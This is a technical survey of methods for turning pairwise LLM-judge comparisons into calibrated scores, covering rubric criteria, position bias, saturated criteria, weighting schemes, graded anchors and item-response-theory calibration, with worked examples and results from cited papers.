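The full system adds three steps to the basic pairwise method. It splits tied criteria into finer ones, discards any verdict on a criterion that changes when the two programs swap places, and gives the judge written guidance on things people care about that the model tends to miss. The guidance comes from a separate fifth of the data and accounts for 3.1 of the 4.5 points gained over the basic method. It also raised agreement on the web development tasks from 61.1% to 64.2% when the judge marked each output separately. So at least some of what a model can learn from human comparisons is useful when it judges one output.

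This experiment used separate marks to predict a choice between two programs, which is the reverse of what a team needs when it has comparisons and wants scores. The low figures don't show that the separate marks were poor measures of whether a program was good enough to use.

Comparing two outputs can hide what both lack. In one pair, the request was for a program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell depends on three cells in the row above. One generated criterion was that the user can change the number of rows or cells while the program runs. Neither program allows this, but the judge awarded the criterion to program B. If the programs had been scored separately, both should have received zero on this criterion.

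The direct comparison favoured program A for its simplicity, while the full system favoured B for its coloured output and its handling of the edges, among other things. The published code shows a plainer reason to prefer B. Rule 30 has eight cases, one for each combination of three cells, and program A gets three of them wrong. It prints a single mark that moves diagonally across the screen instead of the Rule 30 pattern. Of the five criteria listed in support of B, the closest to this concerns applying the rule consistently to all cells. Whether a program gives the right value in all eight cases can be checked without a second program, and A would fail that check.

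### Standards that shift with the pair

A list of criteria drawn from comparisons may also mix standards that the judge never applied to the same pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "situational preference" for a judge whose criteria change from pair to pair even though the question stays the same. For example, a judge might reward detail when comparing A with B and brevity when comparing B with C.

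To test for this, Feng and colleagues had a model write one rubric per question and use it to judge every pair of answers to that question. Each of the 650 questions had six answers from the same model, so the answers were close in quality. The judge saw every pair in both orders. Without a rubric, its verdict depended on the order in 42.7% of pairs, and the fixed rubric reduced this to 35.8%. Making the 30 verdicts for a question fit a consistent ranking required changing 6.7 of them on average without a rubric and 6.0 with it.

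The results appear to come from one judge model, and they could have causes other than shifting standards. Writing a rubric might help because the model does more reasoning before it answers. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the highest reasoning setting only reduced the order effect to 41.6%. A better control would be to write a new rubric for every pair. If that worked as well as the fixed rubric, shifting standards would not be the explanation.

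Most of the inconsistency remained even with the fixed rubric. A consistent judge can also be wrong, since one that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with criteria taken from judges' explanations of their verdicts. A reason given in one comparison may never have applied to the other outputs, so it makes sense to look for reasons that recur across many pairs.

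### Criteria written from a contrast

Some methods derive criteria directly from the difference between a preferred output and a rejected one. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. A model first analyses each output separately on qualities relevant to the prompt, quoting passages that support its analysis. It then writes a short list of rules that explain why one output won. Liu and colleagues keep the list only if a judge following it picks the same winner. They use about 3,000 such examples to train a model that writes rules for new pairs.

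The rules work well in comparisons, with an average accuracy of 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% for rules written in one step and 76.4% for a judge with no rules. But the model that writes the rules and the judge that applies them are each given both outputs, so these figures don't measure how well the rules would work on a single output.

In one example, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. The preferred output is short and complete, while the rejected one is long, full of headings and bullet points, and breaks off mid-sentence. The model wrote two rules, one against breaking off and one against unrequested headings and bullet points. Anyone can check either rule in a single output. But a complete summary with a few useful headings would break the second rule, and readers might not mind. The rejected output had both faults, so this comparison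 can't show which one mattered. Checking that the rules favor the preferred output doesn't help, because either rule would do so alone.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test one criterion at a time. A model writes an output that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. If a judge prefers the original, the criterion seems to matter. This test has a flaw, which they illustrate with a question about which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime. The criterion is that the answer should check the options in at least two steps. Editing out the steps leaves only the answer "29", so the judge prefers the original. But the judge may prefer it because it has an explanation at all, not because the explanation has two steps.

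A second test therefore works in the other direction. The model writes the best output it can while breaking the criterion, such as an answer that explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and then edits that output to meet the criterion. In this example, the judge finds the two versions equally good, so the criterion is dropped. A criterion is kept only if meeting it improves the output in both tests.

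Testing the rule about headings would mean writing the best possible executive summary with headings and then removing them. If judges don't prefer the version without headings, the rule probably reflected a coincidence in the original pair.

Yang and colleagues then apply the surviving criteria to one output at a time, so their study tests more directly whether criteria carry over to single outputs. A separate model answers yes or no for each output on every criterion, and the output with more yeses wins. Across nine test sets, this method picked the better output 79.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for criteria that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy was 77.3% when criteria had to pass only the test that makes a strong output break the criterion, and 76.1% with only the other test.

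Criteria that a team has vetted through comparisons can work on single outputs, but how well they work seems to depend on the subject. On one of the benchmarks, accuracy was 91.3% for mathematics, 69.7% for code and 68.0% for general chat. This fits the idea that criteria about facts carry over better than criteria about degree, although code and chat may simply be harder to judge. The judge never compared outputs on the same criteria in this experiment, so we can't tell how much marking them separately reduces accuracy.

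The same paper also gives evidence that reading a list of criteria is an unreliable way to find the bad ones. Yang and colleagues took good rubrics and added one criterion to each that sounded plausible but was harmful. On health questions, a model identified the better rubric 40% of the time when it read both versions, and 91% of the time when it compared outputs written to satisfy each version. On another benchmark, the figures were 72% and 84%. Yang and colleagues warn that a model used as the judge may misjudge outputs it can't verify, such as complex code.

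### Criteria that every strong output meets

A criterion can pass all these tests and still do nothing to separate the outputs a team now has. If a share $p$ of outputs meets a yes-or-no criterion, two outputs picked at random differ on it with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ on a criterion is 50% when half the outputs meet it, 18% when nine in ten do, and about 2% when 99 in 100 do. At that point the criterion is saturated, and it adds the same amount to nearly every score.

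In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three university students of Korean language and literature scored 6 Korean essays by school students and 24 by language models, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays received the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings and for suitable register in 70, so these two criteria could hardly help anyone choose between two of the models.

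In the comparison with the school students, however, the models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and spelling and register accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7%. The size of the gap may not generalise, because the sample is small and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models. But the comparison shows that whether a criterion is saturated depends on the outputs, since spelling still separated the students' essays from the models' when it no longer separated the models' essays from each other.

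School students had the highest average scores for natural Korean phrasing and creative content. These criteria might have distinguished between strong essays, but readers agreed poorly on them. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between individual readers was below 0.2 for both criteria and 0.605 for the total score. A team that drops its saturated criteria may therefore be left with the ones its judges apply least consistently.

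Splitting a criterion into finer ones is another option. *CriterAlign* does this whenever two programs tie on a criterion, but splitting raised agreement with human choices only from 61.8% to 62.2%. It also brings back the problem of criteria that fit only one pair, since the model writes the finer criteria by looking for differences between the two programs.

A team loses little by deleting a saturated criterion, one that every output so far has met, if it only needs to choose between outputs. Liu and colleagues randomly removed a few criteria from the lists in an existing set of training data, and accuracy at predicting preferences fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. The criterion still matters for scoring a single output, because the next lease summary may be the first to leave out the notice period. The team can keep it as a requirement and report it separately from the total, so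 that a summary doesn't earn a high score mainly for meeting criteria that all the summaries meet.

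## Combining the criteria: weights and trade-offs

Even if every criterion in a rubric works for a single output, the total can be wrong, because it also depends on how much each criterion counts. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One names Paris, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line. Anyone can check the city, the heading and the closing line without seeing a second answer, but with equal weights the wrong answer scores higher.

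Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, an output that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative output because three nearly identical criteria each give that output credit for its recommendation.

### What preferences reveal about the weights

Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the marks of outputs A and B on criterion $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The scores $S_A$ and $S_B$ are weighted sums of these marks, so the induced preference depends only on the sign of the difference:

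$$S_A - S_B = \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)$$

If A and B have the same mark on a criterion, $a_k - b_k$ is zero and the weight doesn't affect the comparison. If this happens in every pair that the judges compared, any weight for that criterion fits their preferences equally well. But the weight still affects the score of a single output, because there is no second mark to cancel the first.

Suppose a team collects comparisons of answers about treating a child's fever. Every answer recommends a safe dose, so the answers differ only in whether they are complete and whether they are brief. When one is complete and the other is brief, judges prefer the complete one. The team therefore gives completeness a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, but the comparisons contain no information about the weight for a safe dose. Here are two new answers scored with two possible weights:

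| Weight for a safe dose | Safe, brief, incomplete | Unsafe, brief, complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 7 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

Both weights reproduce all the preferences the team collected. With a pass mark of 0.7, only the dangerous answer passes under the first weight, and only the safe one passes under the second.

A team that fits its weights by regression may not notice this. Many fitting methods penalise large weights, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any criterion that never differs between the outputs. The team could easily misread that zero as evidence that judges don't care about safety.

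Some other weights are also hard to recover. If every complete answer cites a source and no incomplete answer does, the preferences determine only the sum of the weights for completeness and citation. If output A is better than output B on some criteria and worse on none, A has the higher total under any positive weights. So if judges always choose the output with the higher total, only pairs in which each output is better on at least one criterion show how judges trade one criterion against another.

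Criteria may conflict in only a small share of comparisons. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one side was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so at most 22% could reveal a trade-off.

### When the rubric leaves the winner open

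Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Output A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Output B recommends one option in a few words.

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
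| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score of A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Score of B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

The rubric doesn't rank its criteria, so either set of weights is consistent with it, and people who agree on all eight marks could still disagree about which output is better.

To test whether a rubric determines a winner, the team first decides which weightings are admissible, meaning it would accept them. It then finds A's smallest and largest leads over B across all of these weightings. A wins if its smallest lead is above zero, and B wins if A's largest lead is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. In the campus example, if every weighting between the two in the table is admissible, A's lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither output wins.

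With this test, a team can often settle a comparison without agreeing on exact weights. Of the two lease summaries, A has the correct dates, B is more thorough, and both meet the other two criteria. A's lead is the weight of correct dates minus the weight of thoroughness, so the team only needs to agree that correct dates matter more to choose A.

The same approach works for a pass mark, but the team has to agree on more. If the weights add up to 1, summary A scores 1 minus the weight of thoroughness. With a pass mark of 0.7, A is sure to pass only if the team agrees that thoroughness should count for at most 0.3. Agreeing that dates matter more than thoroughness isn't enough, since weights of 0.45 for dates and 0.40 for thoroughness would give A only 0.6.

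Pan and colleagues tried such partial agreements on HUMAINE. They first let each of the four criteria weigh between 0.20 and 0.40. An output that is better on three criteria and worse on one then always wins, because its lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. This settled 756 more comparisons. When people had chosen an overall winner, the result contradicted their choice in 3.9% of these comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those that needed no assumption about weights.

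In a second version, the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety could have a weight of up to 0.55. The other three criteria together were no longer guaranteed to outweigh it, which left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided.

### How judges resolve conflicts

Model judges often pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one. Pan and colleagues tested this with TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as saying which of two numbers is larger. A program checks each output for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and a required word. In the main experiment, the judges saw only which output was better on each criterion. They were told to choose an output only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report any conflict as undecided. They were also told not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

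Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off answered correctly whenever there was no conflict, but they picked winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the two outputs. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same output both times, that output was better on more criteria. The models behaved as if they were counting criteria, which amounts to weighting them equally, although the instructions ruled this out.

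Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when models had the exact results for each criterion. Three models made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgements. Errors were more common when models had to read the outputs and mark the criteria themselves. Under the same rule, Qwen3-8B wrongly picked a winner in 84 of 400 judgements of conflicts, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and the stronger GPT-6.1-sol in none.

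But when the prompt no longer gave a rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, even though it could have answered that the rubric didn't determine one. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". Picking a winner isn't necessarily a mistake, since the prompt asked for an overall assessment and people make such trade-offs all the time. But a team that wants to turn the verdicts into scores can't tell which weights to use.

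GPT-6.1-sol's verdicts also seemed to depend on how many criteria favored each side. It picked a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one, and 96% of those with four against one. A team that splits accuracy into three criteria may therefore give accuracy more influence over the verdict without meaning to. Replacing the weighted sum with a final judge, as *CriterAlign* does, hides the weights, but the judge still has to make the trade-offs.

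Even a correct rule for combining criteria can fail to predict a person's overall choice if it uses other people's judgements of those criteria. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of outputs on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied the rule that a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using each rater's own judgements, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. Using the average of the other three raters' judgements, it did so in 28.8% of the same cases. The result was similar using just one other rater's judgements, so averaging wasn't the main cause.

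This rule doesn't depend on any particular weights, so better weights wouldn't have removed the disagreement. But the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a rater who has already decided that A is better may adjust the individual judgements to match, which would make the 0.6% artificially low.

### Agreeing about the qualities but not the winner

People can also agree about the qualities of two outputs and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven people to judge two replies to a request to complete a rhyme beginning "Off with your". The first reply said the rhyme was unfamiliar, offered a version about a hat and flat feet, and warned that it might not be what the user wanted. The second was just "Off with your shoes, Dance till you lose!"

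All seven agreed that the first reply was more hedged and the second more direct. But two preferred the first and five the second. The simplest explanation is that they gave different weights to caution and directness. They might also have disagreed about something the researchers didn't ask about, such as which rhyme was better.

The pattern was similar across 21 such cases, chosen because model judges disagreed about the winner. Pairs of people agreed on 92.8% of individual qualities but only 57.6% of overall winners. Averaging the scores of people with different priorities gives a compromise that may match nobody's preferences, so a team needs to decide whose priorities the score should reflect.

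Cao and colleagues found much the same with model judges. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of individual qualities. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important ones, such as factual accuracy (64.2%), so different weights explain only part of the disagreement over winners. When two judges had both judged at least 20 of the same qualities consistently and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

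### Four ways to set the weights

Teams can make all the weights equal, ask experts for them, fit them to preferences, or derive them by comparing the criteria with each other.

| Method | What it assumes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | All criteria matter equally and none overlap | Several minor criteria outweigh an essential one |
| Stated by experts | Experts can turn importance into numbers | An output fails an essential criterion and still passes |
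| Fitted to preferences | The compared outputs resemble those the team will score, and the judges' trade-offs are the ones it wants | Weights are zero or have the wrong sign, or change from one dataset to another |
| Comparisons of criteria | One criterion matters more than another regardless of how badly an output fails each | The comparisons form cycles |

**Equal weights** are simple and require no data, but they treat every mark as equally reliable, as *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out. A doubtful verdict on tone therefore counts as much as a confident verdict on a date. Overlap between two similar criteria is easy to check by deleting one and seeing whether the ranking changes.

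*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) argues that equal weights ignore how well each criterion separates outputs, and proposes deriving the weights from that separation. This could help with ranking, but a safety criterion that nearly every output meets would presumably get little weight.

Experts can give weight to a criterion such as safe dosage even if no answer has ever recommended an unsafe dose. They don't always have to choose exact numbers. For example, Xie and colleagues describe rubrics that divide criteria into hard and soft ones, with a fixed weight for each type.

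Experts can still get the weights wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) examined rubrics written by experts for professional and command-line tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the experts tended to give larger weights to criteria that a panel of five simulated experts considered less essential. The human experts may have been right in some of these cases, since a language model played the panel members.

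Aich and colleagues also propose a check that a team can do by hand. An output that fails only criterion $k$ keeps this share of the full score:

$$1 - \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The team calculates this for each essential criterion and looks at the highest result. With the lease rubric's weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, a summary that fails only on the dates scores 0.5, while one that leaves out only the notice period scores 5/6, or about 0.83. If both criteria are essential, a pass mark of 0.8 is too low, because the second summary would pass.

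With a pass mark of 0.8, changing the weights can solve this for at most four criteria, because a criterion needs more than 20% of the total weight for its failure alone to make an output fail. If more than four criteria should have that effect, it is better to make them requirements that an output must meet whatever its total score.

**Fitting weights to preferences** makes the trade-offs match those judges made. Cao and colleagues had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of outputs on 87 qualities. They fitted a weight to each quality so that the weighted total predicted which output each dataset labelled as better. On pairs not used for fitting, the weighted totals averaged 72.0% agreement with these labels, compared with 66.5% for the judges' own verdicts.

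Learning the weights doesn't seem to need much data. In the three datasets where Cao and colleagues varied the number of labelled pairs, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 pairs. Keeping only the six qualities with the largest weights preserved 70% to 87% of the gain for the four judges they tested. But weights from one dataset may not suit another. For example, the preferred answers tended to be wordier in the Nectar dataset and less wordy in PPE Best-of-K.

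The judges in this experiment always compared two outputs on each quality. To score single outputs, a team would need to mark each output on its own, and the results don't show whether the same weights would work with those marks.

A handful of preferences is probably too few to determine a rater's weights. Pan and colleagues narrowed down the weights of 80 MultiPref raters using up to four comparisons per rater in which the criteria favored different outputs. If a rater prefers a more helpful output to a more truthful one, for example, helpfulness must have the larger weight. For two raters, no set of weights fit all their choices. For the rest, the narrowed weights implied a winner in 110 more comparisons. The raters had chosen a winner in 106 of these, and the implied winner was wrong in 16 (15%).

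**Comparing the criteria** in pairs is the approach that Yang, Pan and colleagues take in *Not All Criteria Matter*. A model sees the prompt and the rubric and says which of two criteria matters more. It does this for every pair of criteria, in both orders. If both answers agree, the method treats the more important criterion as, say, twice as important, and otherwise it treats the two as equal. For three of the lease criteria, the results might look like this:

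| | Dates | Notice period | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice period | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Thoroughness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each number shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. No weights could match the table exactly. If dates matter twice as much as the notice period, and the notice period twice as much as thoroughness, dates should matter four times as much as thoroughness, but the table gives a ratio of 2. The table's principal eigenvector provides a compromise, with weights of 0.49 for dates, 0.31 for the notice period and 0.20 for thoroughness.

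If the comparisons instead formed a cycle, all three weights would be equal. The method measures this inconsistency and, if it is too high, has the model reconsider its comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of output pairs, with a model marking each output separately. The marks stayed the same and only the weights changed. On average, the weighted total picked the preferred output in these shares of pairs:

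| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Stated by a model for all criteria at once | 73.2% |
| Reduced for criteria that tend to go together | 74.7% |
| From comparisons of criteria | 75.7% |

Comparing the criteria was the most accurate method on all six sets, though the researchers chose some of its settings separately for each set, which may have raised its accuracy. Reducing the weights of correlated criteria gave more than half of the improvement over equal weights, and it does not require knowing which criteria matter most. Much of the problem with equal weights may therefore come from counting the same quality more than once.

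*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found less benefit from changing the weights. It also kept the criteria and marks fixed, and started with weights based on a model's ratings of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Neither organising the criteria into a hierarchy nor adjusting for overlap improved the results consistently. The paper concludes that the choice of criteria matters more than how they are combined. It didn't compare these weights with equal weights, so the two papers conflict mainly over whether adjusting for overlap helps.

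Weights may matter more for scoring than a difference of a few percentage points in pairwise accuracy suggests. When both outputs in a pair meet a criterion, its weight can't affect which one wins. If both answers recommend a safe dose, for example, comparing them can't show that the dose criterion has far too little weight. A team can check for this by changing only the dose in a good answer to an unsafe one and seeing whether the score falls below the pass mark.

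## Fixing the scale with anchors, shared criteria and human grades

Even with good weights, scores that come from comparisons still lack a fixed zero and unit. To turn a comparison score $s$ into a grade, a team needs two more numbers for each prompt:

$$\text{grade} = a + b \times s$$

Here $a$ is the grade of an output that scores zero, and $b$ is the number of grade points per unit of score. A team can get both numbers from outputs whose grades it already knows, from yes-or-no criteria that apply to every prompt, or from a small set of human grades. Comparing outputs across prompts puts their scores on the same scale, but it doesn't show which scores are good enough.

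### Adding outputs of known grade

In the lease example, summaries A, B and C scored 1.50, 0.41 and 0. The team adds two older summaries of the same lease, which lawyers graded 2 and 4 out of 5, and the judges compare these anchors with A, B and C. With C still at zero, the anchors score −1 and 1. A difference of two in score therefore matches a difference of two in grade, so the slope $b$ is 1 and the intercept $a$ is 3. A, B and C get grades of 4.5, 3.4 and 3.0, and only A meets a pass mark of 3.5.

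A single anchor would leave $b$ unknown. Two are enough if the judges value the same things as the lawyers, and if equal steps in score correspond to equal steps in grade. A third anchor makes it possible to check both assumptions.

Schools already use anchors to put scores on a shared scale. No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, began with a pilot of 256 pupils in 2016 and has since assessed more than 2 million pieces of writing, according to its *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*. A school that runs its own session can put its pupils on the national scale by following the organisation's *How to add public anchors to an in-house task*. Before judging starts, a teacher adds the anchors, which are scripts from an earlier national session that span the range of scores for that year group. After judging, the new scripts have scores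 on the same scale as the anchors, and the school can convert those scores into writing ages.

Anchors can also help a judge score one output at a time. Humphry and Heldsinger (2020), in *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, had 23 teachers make 3,532 comparisons of 160 stories by children aged 5 to 12. From these comparisons, they fitted Bradley–Terry scores and picked 17 stories spread along the scale as anchors. Other teachers then scored stories one at a time by deciding which anchor each story matched, or which two it fell between, using short descriptions of each level. Each story took about 7.4 minutes. The average correlation between two teachers' scores was 0.835 in one group and 0.863 in another.

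A correlation doesn't show whether one teacher is harsher than another, though. A few teachers gave scores about 30 points below everyone else's average, on a scale where the standard deviation between stories was 64. A story near a pass mark could fail because a harsher teacher graded it. Humphry and Heldsinger also have a commercial interest in the method, because government agencies license software they developed for it.

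The children wrote their stories in response to several different prompts, so the teachers were already comparing across prompts. They could do this because they were judging skill at writing stories, which shows whatever the story is about. Judging a lease summary is different because its accuracy depends on the lease. An AI team that compares outputs only within a prompt needs separate anchors for every prompt. With two anchors per prompt, 1,000 prompts would mean grading 2,000 outputs. Even exam boards find it hard to obtain graded anchors. *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts* (2022) describes a shortage of graded scripts from past years and the time and expense of standardising scripts.

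Anchors keep scores on the same scale from one session to the next, but someone first has to decide what the scores mean. Humphry and Heldsinger set the average of their scores to 330 and the standard deviation to 80, and they call this choice of unit and origin arbitrary. A school that wants a pass mark still has to read the anchors and decide which one is just good enough to pass.

It also makes sense to check the link between two sessions. For exams, *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, a study from Cambridge Assessment, explains that an independent check needs some students who took both exams, some questions that appear in both, or a third test that students from both groups took. An AI team could similarly ask the same people to grade a few outputs from each session and see whether their grades agree with the linked scores.

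### Comparing outputs to different prompts

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes ordinary preference datasets as disconnected, because every comparison stays within one prompt. The obvious remedy is to add some comparisons across prompts. The judge sees two prompts with one output each and decides which output responds better to its own prompt. A single Bradley–Terry fit can then score the outputs from all the prompts together.

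Earlier, separate fits gave the same three scores to A, B and C, whose dates are correct, and to D, E and F, which summarise a second lease and get its end date wrong. Now suppose that A beats D in 95% of comparisons. The odds are 19 to 1, so the gap is log 19, or 2.94:

| Summary | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.50 | −1.44 |
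| E | 0.41 | −2.54 |
| F | 0 | −2.94 |

Even the worst summary with correct dates now outranks the best one without them. A team can estimate the missing offset by comparing a single pair enough times, but it should link several pairs, because with only one link it can't tell whether the judges were more decisive about one lease than the other. The table still doesn't show whether C is good enough to send to a tenant.

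Each of these comparisons takes more work than an ordinary one because the judge has to read two leases. The method also assumes that judges agree on what doing the job well means for different prompts, which is close to the absolute standard that comparisons were meant to avoid. Judges might disagree, for example, about whether a fair answer to a hard question is better than a good answer to an easy one, so the team has to settle that in the instructions.

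The best evidence for cross-prompt comparisons comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of outputs from six language models. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 outputs, and the picks were better when the training pairs came from different prompts. This is probably because outputs to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to spot. In one of their calculations, an annotator who labels 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly would label 84% correctly if the variance in quality were ten times as large.

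The gain was largest when the two outputs for each prompt were similar in quality, and it nearly vanished when the training data paired the best of ten outputs with the worst. When Sun and colleagues drew pairs at random, as most teams do, the two outputs were about as close in quality as those in the similar pairs.

But their annotator was an existing reward model with added noise. It already scored every output, whatever the prompt, so it could compare outputs across prompts without the confusion a person might have. The test also measured how well the reward models picked an output for a given prompt, which doesn't require a common scale. It is still unknown whether people can compare outputs across prompts consistently enough to build such a scale.

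### Combining a tournament with shared criteria

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) replace the anchor outputs with criteria. They work on search, where the prompt is a query and the outputs are documents that may be relevant to it. Their method uses comparisons to order the documents and five yes-or-no criteria, the same for every query, to set the scale.

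The comparisons form a tournament. A model judge, Qwen3.5-397B, reads ten of a query's 150 documents at a time and gives each a number from −5 to 5. Schmidt and colleagues keep only the differences between these numbers, which they convert into a win probability for each of the 45 pairs in the group. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities to give every document a tournament score. The first groups are random, and later ones contain documents ranked close together whose order is still uncertain, especially near the top.

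Next, the judge marks every document on the five criteria:

| Criterion | The document passes if it | Discrimination γ | Difficulty β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical Relevance | is about something related to the query | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| Information Utility | has specific information that helps | 1.05 | −2.00 |
| Entity/Detail Match | discusses the particular thing the query names | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| Direct Answer | answers the main question explicitly | 1.16 | 0.71 |
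| Thorough Treatment | covers the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 |

The judge is told to rate each document on its own, but it again reads ten at a time, so it could still be comparing them. Each document appears about seven times, in a different group each time.

The last two columns come from item response theory, a model of tests whose questions differ in difficulty. If two students sit different tests, 6 out of 10 on the hard one may show more ability than 8 out of 10 on the easy one. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, both on one scale, and estimates them together from the answers. Questions that appear on both tests make the students comparable. In this case the documents are the students and the criteria are the questions. The chance that a document with ability $\theta$ passes a criterion is

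$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\gamma(\theta - \beta)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A document whose ability equals the difficulty $\beta$ passes half the time. The discrimination $\gamma$ controls how sharply the chance rises around that point.

Five yes-or-no answers are too few to separate 150 documents, so many would tie on ability. Schmidt and colleagues therefore calculate the ability from the tournament score instead:

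$$\text{calibrated score} = \tau \times \text{tournament score} + \alpha$$

Every query has its own $\tau$ and $\alpha$. They play the same roles as $b$ and $a$ did with the anchor outputs, and the answers to the five criteria determine them. Suppose that, for some query, half the documents with a tournament score of 2 give a direct answer, and half of those with a score of 4 treat the topic thoroughly. The calibrated scores at these two points must equal the two difficulties:

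$$2\tau + \alpha = 0.71 \qquad 4\tau + \alpha = 4.12$$

This gives a $\tau$ of about 1.7 and an $\alpha$ of about −2.7. The real fit uses all the answers for all the queries at once and estimates the difficulties and discriminations along with $\tau$ and $\alpha$.

To see what the two numbers do, take two documents with tournament scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and calculate their chances of passing Direct Answer:

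| τ | α | Document at 1.5 | Document at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The first document leads the second by the same tournament margin in every row. In the first row it probably answers the question, but in the second row both documents are poor. In one collection, $\tau$ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 for most queries, so a given tournament margin meant about three times as much for some queries as for others. The average $\alpha$ was −5.64, because most of the 150 documents for a typical query are irrelevant.

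Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query. If two documents have tournament scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, their calibrated scores differ by $\tau(s_1 - s_2)$, since $\alpha$ cancels. The fit allows only positive values of $\tau$, so the document that was ahead stays ahead. The criteria therefore can't correct mistakes in the tournament's ranking, and a misleading document that ranks first stays first even if it fails all five criteria.

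The zero point is still a convention, because Schmidt and colleagues set the average difficulty of the criteria to zero. But a team can now express its pass mark in terms of the criteria. If it wants at least a 75% chance that a document answers the question directly, it can require a calibrated score of at least 1.66 for every query in the fit.

### How well the calibrated scores matched human grades

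To test the method, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents from 0 to 4 without seeing any scores. Schmidt and colleagues then averaged the documents' scores and human grades for each query. Across queries, the correlation between the two averages was 0.538 with tournament scores and 0.795 with calibrated scores. Some correlation was possible even before calibration because search systems had ranked the graded documents near the top, and top documents can score further above the rest for some queries than for others.

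Pooling individual documents from all the queries gives a similar picture. The table shows the correlation between score and human grade on three collections:

| Score | NanoBEIR (general search) | BRIGHT (queries that need reasoning) | ViDoRe v3 (business, government and teaching documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Tournament score, standardised for each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
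| Calibrated score | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

The middle row shows that standardising, a common shortcut, made the scores worse than leaving them alone. Standardising subtracts each query's average score and divides by the standard deviation. This makes the numbers look comparable across queries, but it assumes that every query has equally good documents.

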